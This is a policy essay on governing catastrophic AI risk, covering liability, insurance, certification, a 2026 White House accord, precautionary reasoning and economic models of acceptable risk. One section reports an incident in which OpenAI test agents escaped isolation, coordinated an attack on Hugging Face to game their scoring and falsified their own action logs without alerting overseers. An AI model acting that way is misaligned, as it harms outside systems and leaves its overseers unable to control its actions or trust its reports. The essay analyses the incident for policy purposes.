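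In the trillion-dollar example, the company ignores $90 billion of the expected loss. If a near miss has a 20 percent chance of happening, a penalty of $450 billion would add the missing $90 billion to the company's expected loss. The company would then face the full $100 billion and would pay for the $20 billion precaution, provided that the precaution reduced the chance of near misses and disasters by the same proportion. But if a near miss has only a 5 percent chance, the penalty would have to be $1.8 trillion, which the company doesn't have. The method therefore works only for dangers that usually produce near misses first, which excludes a model that behaves well until it causes a catastrophe.

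American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm, and $450 billion is 9,000 times $50 million. The court has sometimes considered potential harm, as in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where it upheld an award 526 times the actual damages. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) forbids courts to use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and most of the potential victims of an AI disaster would be outside it. A legislature could avoid some of these limits by setting civil fines for near misses. Large penalties would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, which are among the best sources of information about what could go wrong.

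Weil's other fix is compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for more dangerous models. A company that had to insure against the whole $10 trillion would pay a premium of at least $100 billion. If spending the $20 billion halved the risk, a competent insurer would cut the premium by about $50 billion, so the company would make the investment. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company, as insurers inspect factories and ships.

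No insurer can write such a policy, however. The insurance broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, had about $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024. A rule requiring full coverage would therefore effectively ban models that could do trillions of dollars of damage. Some people would welcome that, but the officials who estimate the worst case would then be deciding which models to ban, which is closer to precautionary regulation than to a market. Nuclear power is the usual precedent for a compromise. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators carry private insurance and share a pool of about $16 billion, and the law caps their liability above that.

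Insurers have so far been wary of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, began offering insurers exclusions for generative AI. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had coverage of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one source said the figure was too high. Coverage of $300 million would pay for 0.03 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

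Insurers worry most that AI losses could all arrive together. House fires are mostly independent, so an insurer that covers 10,000 houses can predict its yearly losses quite well. But a flaw in a popular model could hit 10,000 businesses on the same day. An executive at Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but not thousands of losses from a single mistake by an AI provider.

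A few insurers are moving in the other direction. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI products that perform badly. Another startup, AIUC, combines insurance with safety standards for agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that AIUC's certification now comes with an established type of security audit and includes new tests every quarter. These products could make everyday business uses of AI safer, but they are far too small to influence how a frontier company handles a risk to the whole economy.

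### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the White House's AI plan, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that government authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could choose to join one and meet its standards of care. In exchange, people harmed when a customer misused the developer's models could no longer sue the developer in tort.

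Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He points out that developers update their models almost weekly, and that legal thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed some of the most capable ones. The certifiers he proposes would therefore examine the whole company, including its research and internal processes, instead of one model at a time. They would compete on cost and method, so people could see which approach works best. A certifier could also pass safety information between rival companies, which might face antitrust problems if they shared it directly.

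Developers would join only if the protection were worth more to them than the cost of certification. If a developer expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $200 million a year and certification costs $50 million, it gains $150 million by joining. But if courts usually blame the criminal and not the developer, the lawsuits might cost it only $10 million, and it would stay out. The scheme therefore needs strong liability to attract companies, but removes that liability once they join. Careless developers may also stay out if they think they can escape lawsuits anyway.

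Victims would also lose, because a hospital attacked by a criminal using a certified model could sue only the criminal, who is probably hard to find and unable to pay. Once certified, the developer would have less financial reason to do more than the standard required. Liability gives developers a financial reason to take any precaution that works, including those no certifier has thought of.

Competition among certifiers could also lower their standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities and could switch to a more generous agency. To prevent this, Ball's scheme would have the government audit certifiers and allow it to revoke the license of any that ignored violations. Developers that acted recklessly or deceitfully would also lose their protection. These safeguards depend on the government agency having enough expertise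 and independence to notice such failures, which is hard for the same reasons that Ball distrusts a central regulator. Still, checking a handful of certifiers is easier than checking every model.

Ball's protection covers misuse by customers. A developer whose model escaped and did damage without anyone's instructions could still be sued, though it could pay damages only up to the value of the company.

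### The White House Accord

The largest experiment with voluntary commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI). President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk (for xAI), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

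webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) details four layers of control that each company promised. First, the company will monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure they don't enter computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team will check that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator will check it independently. Fourth, a committee of independent board members will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

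The accord contains no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them. But she identifies specific gaps in the accord, which doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, give it a narrow question and publish a favorable answer. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties and state what they did not examine.

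The administration has done more to follow up on the accord than its text requires. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that the task force took this first action after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications.

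On December 3, nine weeks after the signing, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the deadlines has passed, so it is not yet known whether the companies will comply. Hiring an auditor is also a modest test for companies such as Meta, which Zuckerberg says already uses independent evaluators in several areas.

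Karpf doubts that outside inspectors can restrain a company that lets them in voluntarily. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay AI evaluators, noting that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are inspecting. If they earn as much as those employees, he argues, the money will come from people with a stake in the company.

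He draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it, so an honest report would have risked a great deal of income. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. This supports both Karpf and Desai, because auditing public companies remained a private business but needed a law that defined independence and punished those who faked it.

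Voluntary promises can have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, and investors can sue one that misleads them. A company that publicly promised an independent audit and then faked it could face both kinds of lawsuit. But these laws punish false statements, so a company could escape them by openly abandoning its promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

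### Suing before the harm happens

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to act before a catastrophe by blocking further development of the most advanced models, according to the trade publication Claims Journal. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

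An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, avoids the judgment-proof problem. If the court prevents a $10 trillion disaster, it doesn't matter that the company couldn't have paid for it. California's Unfair Competition Law is suited to this because it lets judges forbid unfair practices without proof that the company was negligent.

The plaintiffs still have to show that they have already lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled that an organization can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to fight the practice, which may help Public Citizen. A harder problem is that California judges can decline such cases if deciding them would require making complex economic policy. An order to stop frontier AI development would be an extreme example. The judge would have to decide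 which models are too advanced and how likely a catastrophe is, without a regulator's staff, and the order would not bind developers outside the case.

The suit could also discourage candor. If a chief executive's warnings become evidence against the company, its lawyers will advise silence, and the public will learn less about the danger. But companies that sell shares can't simply keep quiet, because investors can sue them for hiding risks. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

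## Acting before the danger is proven

In its lawsuit, Public Citizen asks a judge to prevent a catastrophe that nobody can yet show is coming. The usual justification for acting so early is the precautionary principle, which environmental lawyers developed for dangers such as pollution. Its weak and strong versions lead to very different rules for AI.

### Weak and strong precaution

A United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in 1992. Under this version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people object to this, because it rules out one excuse for delay and still lets governments weigh costs.

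The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists endorsed a principle of this kind in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. Under such a principle, an AI company could not release a model until it had shown that the model was safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the strong version also covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible.

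*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) mainly objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing. Releasing a model that finds software flaws might help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, but withholding it might stop the hospital from finding those flaws first. If every risky choice must first be proven harmless, the principle forbids both releasing the model and withholding it.

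Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the principle does not require eliminating all risk, nor does it ignore tradeoffs. He values it because it makes companies study the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. This argument is a good one for AI because the developer knows far more about a model than any official does. But a regulator would still have to decide how much proof is enough, and no developer can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every possible use.

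Sunstein accepts narrower rules for the worst risks. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For catastrophes, he would go further and take special precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of huge losses. Second, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Third, risk, where people know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they don't.

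Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is already part of international law and that the right to life obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours. Even if they are right, governments would still have to work out whether licensing, a pause or better defenses would reduce the risk.

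Another argument for precaution is that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as extinction, outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reply that the benefits might be just as large, because powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both the loss and the benefit are infinite, the calculation gives no answer, which is also Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle. Winter and Bullock also doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the total risk if authoritarian states continued development.

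### What waiting is worth

Sunstein's concept of option value is easier to apply to AI because it lets us compare acting now with acting later. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) traces the idea to environmental economics, where precautions can be worth paying for because they keep a society flexible.

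Suppose a company is ready to release a new AI system. If the system is sound, releasing it now is worth 100 to the country. There is a 10 percent chance that it has a serious flaw, in which case releasing it is worth −500. The expected value of releasing now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

If the company waits a year, a sound system is worth only 90, because the country has gone a year without it. But the company can use the year to run a test that catches 80 percent of flaws, and it won't release a system that fails the test.

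| Choice | If the system is sound (90%) | If it has a flaw (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait a year and test | 90 | −100 on average | 71 |
| Wait a year without testing | 90 | −500 | 31 |

Waiting is worth 31 more than releasing now, but only because of what the company learns from the test. The delay itself reduces the average payoff by 9. A test that caught every flaw would raise it by 50, so waiting is better than releasing now only if the test catches more than 9/50, or 18 percent, of flaws.

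The case for waiting also depends on how hard the damage is to undo. If the company could withdraw a flawed system quickly, so that a flaw caused a loss of only 50, releasing now would be worth 85 and waiting 80. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run.

People can agree on waiting without agreeing on the chance of a flaw. With the 80 percent test, waiting is the better choice whenever that chance exceeds about 2.4 percent, so someone who puts it at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent would both wait. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that this helps much. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no solid basis. Car insurers can count past accidents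 and poker players can calculate odds, but forecasters of AI catastrophe can do neither, and their guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. One forecaster might say 20 percent and another 0.1 percent, which would put them on opposite sides of the threshold and lead them to different choices.

Amodei argues that waiting would be more useful now than when a pause was proposed in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thinks studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling later ones. He believes that current models do show the problems researchers need to study, so an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. This forecast comes from the head of a leading company, and it depends on researchers using the time well.

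### If a rival releases first

So far the example assumes that nobody else releases a similar system during the year. If a foreign rival does, customers may adopt its system and stay with it. Suppose the loss from waiting is then 50 instead of 10. The value of waiting falls to 35, which makes releasing now slightly better. The two options are equal when the loss is about 44.

The rival's system might have the same flaw, since developers use similar methods. If the rival is certain to release it and cause the same damage, the company's test prevents nothing, and waiting is worth 31, the same as waiting without a test. Waiting remains better as long as the chance that the rival causes the damage is below 77.5 percent.

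The benefits lost by waiting and the chance that a rival causes the damage anyway may each be too small to change the company's decision, yet change it when combined. If waiting forgoes 30, it is still worth 53. If there is instead a 50 percent chance that the rival causes the same damage anyway, waiting is worth 51. The company should still wait in either case. If both are true, waiting is worth only 33, and the company should release now.

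However, a reckless rival doesn't always change the answer. Suppose the rival's system has a 10 percent chance of an unrelated flaw that would also cause a loss of 500. This lowers the country's expected value by 50 whether the company waits or not. Releasing now is worth −10 and waiting is worth 21, so waiting is still better by 31.

A year may be a long wait in practice. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. A three-month delay would lose fewer customers than a year-long one, but it would leave less time for testing.

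### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, describes a problem lawmakers face in deciding when to act, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. As an example of an early mistake, Collingridge cites a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

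Winter and Bullock give a more recent example, the Audio Home Recording Act. Congress passed it in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that threshold would have taken a new law. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on.

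Policymakers also designed early AI rules mainly for predictive AI, such as programs that score loan applicants. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that some of their assumptions fail for generative AI, which produces text, images and code. General-purpose models have many uses and are harder to evaluate than a loan-scoring program, which has only one use for a regulator to examine. Several companies may also share responsibility for a product built on a general-purpose model.

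Narayanan and Kapoor add that rules can lock in categories too soon. For example, a law might treat all AI in insurance as high-risk, although a program that reads scanned forms is far less dangerous than one that decides claims. Winter and Bullock think such mistakes last because regulations are harder to reverse than people expect. Passing a rule early can therefore also destroy option value.

These examples are persuasive about detailed rules, but they come from people who already doubted early regulation, and acting late can fail too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that regulators were slow to act on social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm the products cause. A rule that misses its target also does less damage than one that blocks something useful. If SB 1047 had become law, for example, it would not have covered DeepSeek's cheap model.

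### Preparing to regulate

In response to the dilemma, Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend heavily on their ability to regulate later, an approach they call radical optionality. They assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that it will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build.

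Most of their measures give officials better information. Developers would report safety results to a federal agency and publish the less sensitive material. Outside auditors would check that developers followed their own safety plans, and employees could report serious dangers without being punished, even if no one had broken a law. Governments would also hire many more experts, test models themselves and help companies guard their models against theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

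The "radical" part is that they think a government that takes transformative AI seriously should spend almost without limit on preparation, even on a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless. They note that Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and they consider even that far too little.

Winter and Bullock admit that officials with new powers may be tempted to use them too soon or against political enemies. They therefore leave broader emergency powers off their list and rely on elected politicians for oversight. This makes the plan safer, but Congress might be too slow to act on a warning from a well-informed agency. It passed only 27 laws in 2023, a figure Winter and Bullock cite to show that a ban on state AI laws would be hard to undo. They also suggest that Congress pass rules now that take effect only if a model reaches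 a defined level of danger. This would help, but lawmakers would have to define the danger in advance, which brings back part of Collingridge's dilemma.

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 supports the warning about unprepared regulators, because outsiders lacked the specifics to judge whether the danger justified the order.

### Making society harder to harm

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses for developers and bans on open-weight models.

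Opponents of precautionary limits on AI models point out that a model usually lacks the context to recognize misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. Limits on models also become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave society dependent on a few suppliers. If every business uses the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

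In their 2026 essay, they name three features that each make a government measure more "extraordinary": it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, it restricts toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order had all three. As a warning, they cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but it eventually gave up most of the restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

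Narayanan and Kapoor are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is different because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. Biological attacks are the hardest case for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA. But if models soon supply the practical skill, as Amodei fears, screening would have to work almost perfectly, and a society might not recover from a single failure.

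Resilience also requires work that governments have neglected for years. Hospitals, schools and small agencies have to improve their defenses, and many public bodies have to cooperate, whereas a government can restrict one AI company with a single order. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this makes restrictions tempting. They accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and they share several proposals with Winter and Bullock, including transparency, whistleblower protection and more technical experts in government.

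### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Much of the evidence in this dispute used to be hypothetical. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for millions of developers. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, investigate on its premises for six days.

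*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

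The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

The investigation was independent but limited. OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The researchers also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

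### Why observers draw different lessons

OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI*. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agrees and is more alarmed. Speaking personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra judges it "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier. Cotra fears that later agents will hide better, so the next warning may be less clear. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

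This reading depends on how fast the agents' abilities grow, since damage was minimal this time, and on whether they would behave the same way outside a hacking test. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said the agent had "not gone rogue" and was cheating at a task it had been set. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, attributes the hack to poor restrictions on the agents and thinks commentators were too quick to believe the industry's stories about its own power. But cheating is compatible with misalignment, since OpenAI wanted the agents to solve their tasks and many of them pursued a passing score instead.

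The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the incident to the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that spread out of control in 1988 and infected about a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the first emergency response team for computer security, and the foundation's commentator wants similar institutions for AI agents instead of bans on risky experiments. The comparison supports learning from accidents, but those institutions took more than 15 years to mature, and the commentator doubts AI will allow as much time.

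In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to OpenAI. On May 26, staff noticed agents using the internet without permission but did not stop them. A monitoring alert followed on June 27, and another on July 5 revealed a serious break-in within OpenAI's systems. The company made partial repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, days before the attack on Hugging Face. It shut down the models on July 23. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating.

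These accounts conflict less than they suggest, because managers can be careless with agents that are also misaligned. But they lead to different policies. Someone who worries mainly about the agents' aims will want slower development, while someone who mainly blames the managers will want penalties and inspections.

The ignored alerts also matter for the value of waiting, because a test helps only if someone acts on the result. If managers acted on one warning in five, a test that detected 80 percent of flaws would stop only 16 percent of them, which is below the 18 percent needed to justify the delay. Because the harm happened before release, a rule that covered only releases would not have prevented it.

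The incident fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions, because these agents took access that nobody had given them. But it also supports them in one respect. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use the best OpenAI or Anthropic models to defend itself, because the Trump administration had made the companies limit those models' cybersecurity abilities, so it used Chinese models instead.

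Winter and Bullock's case for mandatory reporting also looks stronger. As Platformer points out, OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail about what happened, and a less forthcoming company could have kept most of it private.

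## Weighing economic growth against the risk of catastrophe

The waiting example in the previous section used values of 100 for a sound AI system and −500 for a flawed one, but gave no method for estimating them. Economists try to estimate such values from what people already pay to reduce their risk of dying. Their models give the largest acceptable risk of disaster, which a government could compare with forecasts of the actual risk.

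### The largest risk worth taking

Suppose that AI would make everyone richer but has a probability p of killing everyone at the start. Let U0 be welfare without AI and U1 welfare with AI if people survive, and count the welfare of the dead as zero. Accepting AI then gives an average welfare of (1 − p)U1. This is better than U0 if p is less than

p* = 1 − U0/U1.

To calculate p*, economists need a utility function, a formula that turns a person's consumption c into welfare u. A standard one is

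u = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

or u = ū + log c when γ = 1. The curvature parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) derives ū from the usual American figure for the value of preventing one death, about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, this comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumes. If today's consumption is set to 1, today's welfare is therefore 6, and ū is 6, 7 or 6.5 when γ is 1, 2 or 3. The table shows the largest acceptable risk if AI multiplies consumption by ten or makes it unlimited.

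| γ | Welfare today | Welfare with ten times the consumption | Largest acceptable risk | Largest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.30 | 27.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.90 | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

With γ = 2, for example, tenfold consumption raises welfare to 7 − 1/10 = 6.9, so p* = 1 − 6/6.9, or 13 percent. Unlimited consumption would raise welfare only to 7, so it justifies hardly any more risk than tenfold consumption does.

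People become more cautious as they get richer because they have a better life to lose and have already bought what they wanted most. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a 26 percent risk of death for a tenfold rise in consumption, the average person 13 percent, and someone who consumes twice the average 6 percent. A poor country could therefore reasonably accept a risk that a rich country refuses.

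Nobody knows which value of γ, the measure of risk aversion, to use for extinction. Economists estimate γ from ordinary decisions about saving and risk, but Growiec and Prettner (2025) warn in *The Economics of p(doom)* that these estimates may not describe humanity's willingness to risk its existence. They add that a few people with unusually low risk aversion may decide whether to take that risk. A low γ could then predict what happens even if most people would prefer more caution.

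### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with a model in which AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending the world. He calls the 1 percent "completely made up". Society chooses how many years to run the AI.

One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g. It also brings a probability δ of losing lives worth v times consumption, where v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. Society should therefore continue until

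v = g/δ.

Here g/δ is 10. With γ = 1, v rises slowly, reaching 10 after consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, and the world has a 33 percent chance of ending in that time. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 after only 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly danger is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so society should never start.

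In Jones's second model, society either accepts AI once and for all or never uses it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The model also has a discount rate of 1 percent, so each year's welfare counts for 1 percent less than the previous year's. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
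|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When AI only makes people richer, the limits for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are lower than in the tenfold example, because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich without AI.

### Why longer lives reverse the caution

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent when γ is 2. Extra money loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life doesn't lose value in this way. People who accept a risk of dying now in return for a lower risk of dying later are risking years of life for the chance to live longer.

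Without AI, the value placed on future welfare falls by 2 percent a year, 1 percent from discounting and 1 percent from deaths. If AI halves the death rate, this falls to 1.5 percent, and the future becomes worth a third more even if nobody gets richer. If longer lives were the only benefit, the largest acceptable risk of catastrophe would therefore be 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent.

Jones argues that an AI able to produce 10 percent growth would surely also produce new medicines. That is plausible, but the case for taking the risk also requires that there be no safer way to get those medicines. If specialized AI programs could halve the death rate without endangering anyone, the dangerous AI would again add only economic growth, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 4 percent by Jones's formula.

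Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and taking their view would lower every limit in the table.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks how much of its income society should spend on making it safer. The best share of income, s, satisfies

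s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 years of average American consumption, so V is about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and a deliberately low η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk.

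In the full model, optimal spending is much higher, at 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,400 per American per year. This would lower the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The model assumes that the risk comes at the end of the ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The calculation includes only the lives of people alive today.

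Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was very small or spending was ineffective. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main case, for example, society should spend nothing.

The result therefore depends on a number nobody has measured. AI safety research also probably couldn't absorb thousands of dollars per American every year, but the spending doesn't have to go to researchers. Jones compares this spending to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly by cutting back economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Income lost by slowing AI down would likewise count as spending on safety if the slowdown made AI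 safer.

### Why greater potential can justify slower adoption

Jones's models treat AI as a single decision for the whole economy. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) lets each sector switch to AI at a different time. Output grows faster with the new technology than with the old one, but the new technology may turn out to be harmful. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage each year, and some can't switch back. The paper's example is schools that depend on chatbots and can't give them up after discovering that the chatbots harm learning.

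Society learns about the risk of AI by waiting to see whether a disaster occurs. In one numerical example, the chance that AI will lead to a disaster starts at 20 percent, and the disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to appear. If none has appeared, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

Let O and N be the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates gO and gN. A sector produces O with the old technology and αN with the new one, and after a disaster it suffers damage dN each year. It should switch when

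αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gO) + (d − α)N/(ρ − gN)].

The left side is the extra output from switching this year. On the right, μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the chance that it arrives this year if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the sector's total loss from then on. Its first term is the output of the old technology, and its second is the damage minus what the new technology still produces. The discount rate is ρ.

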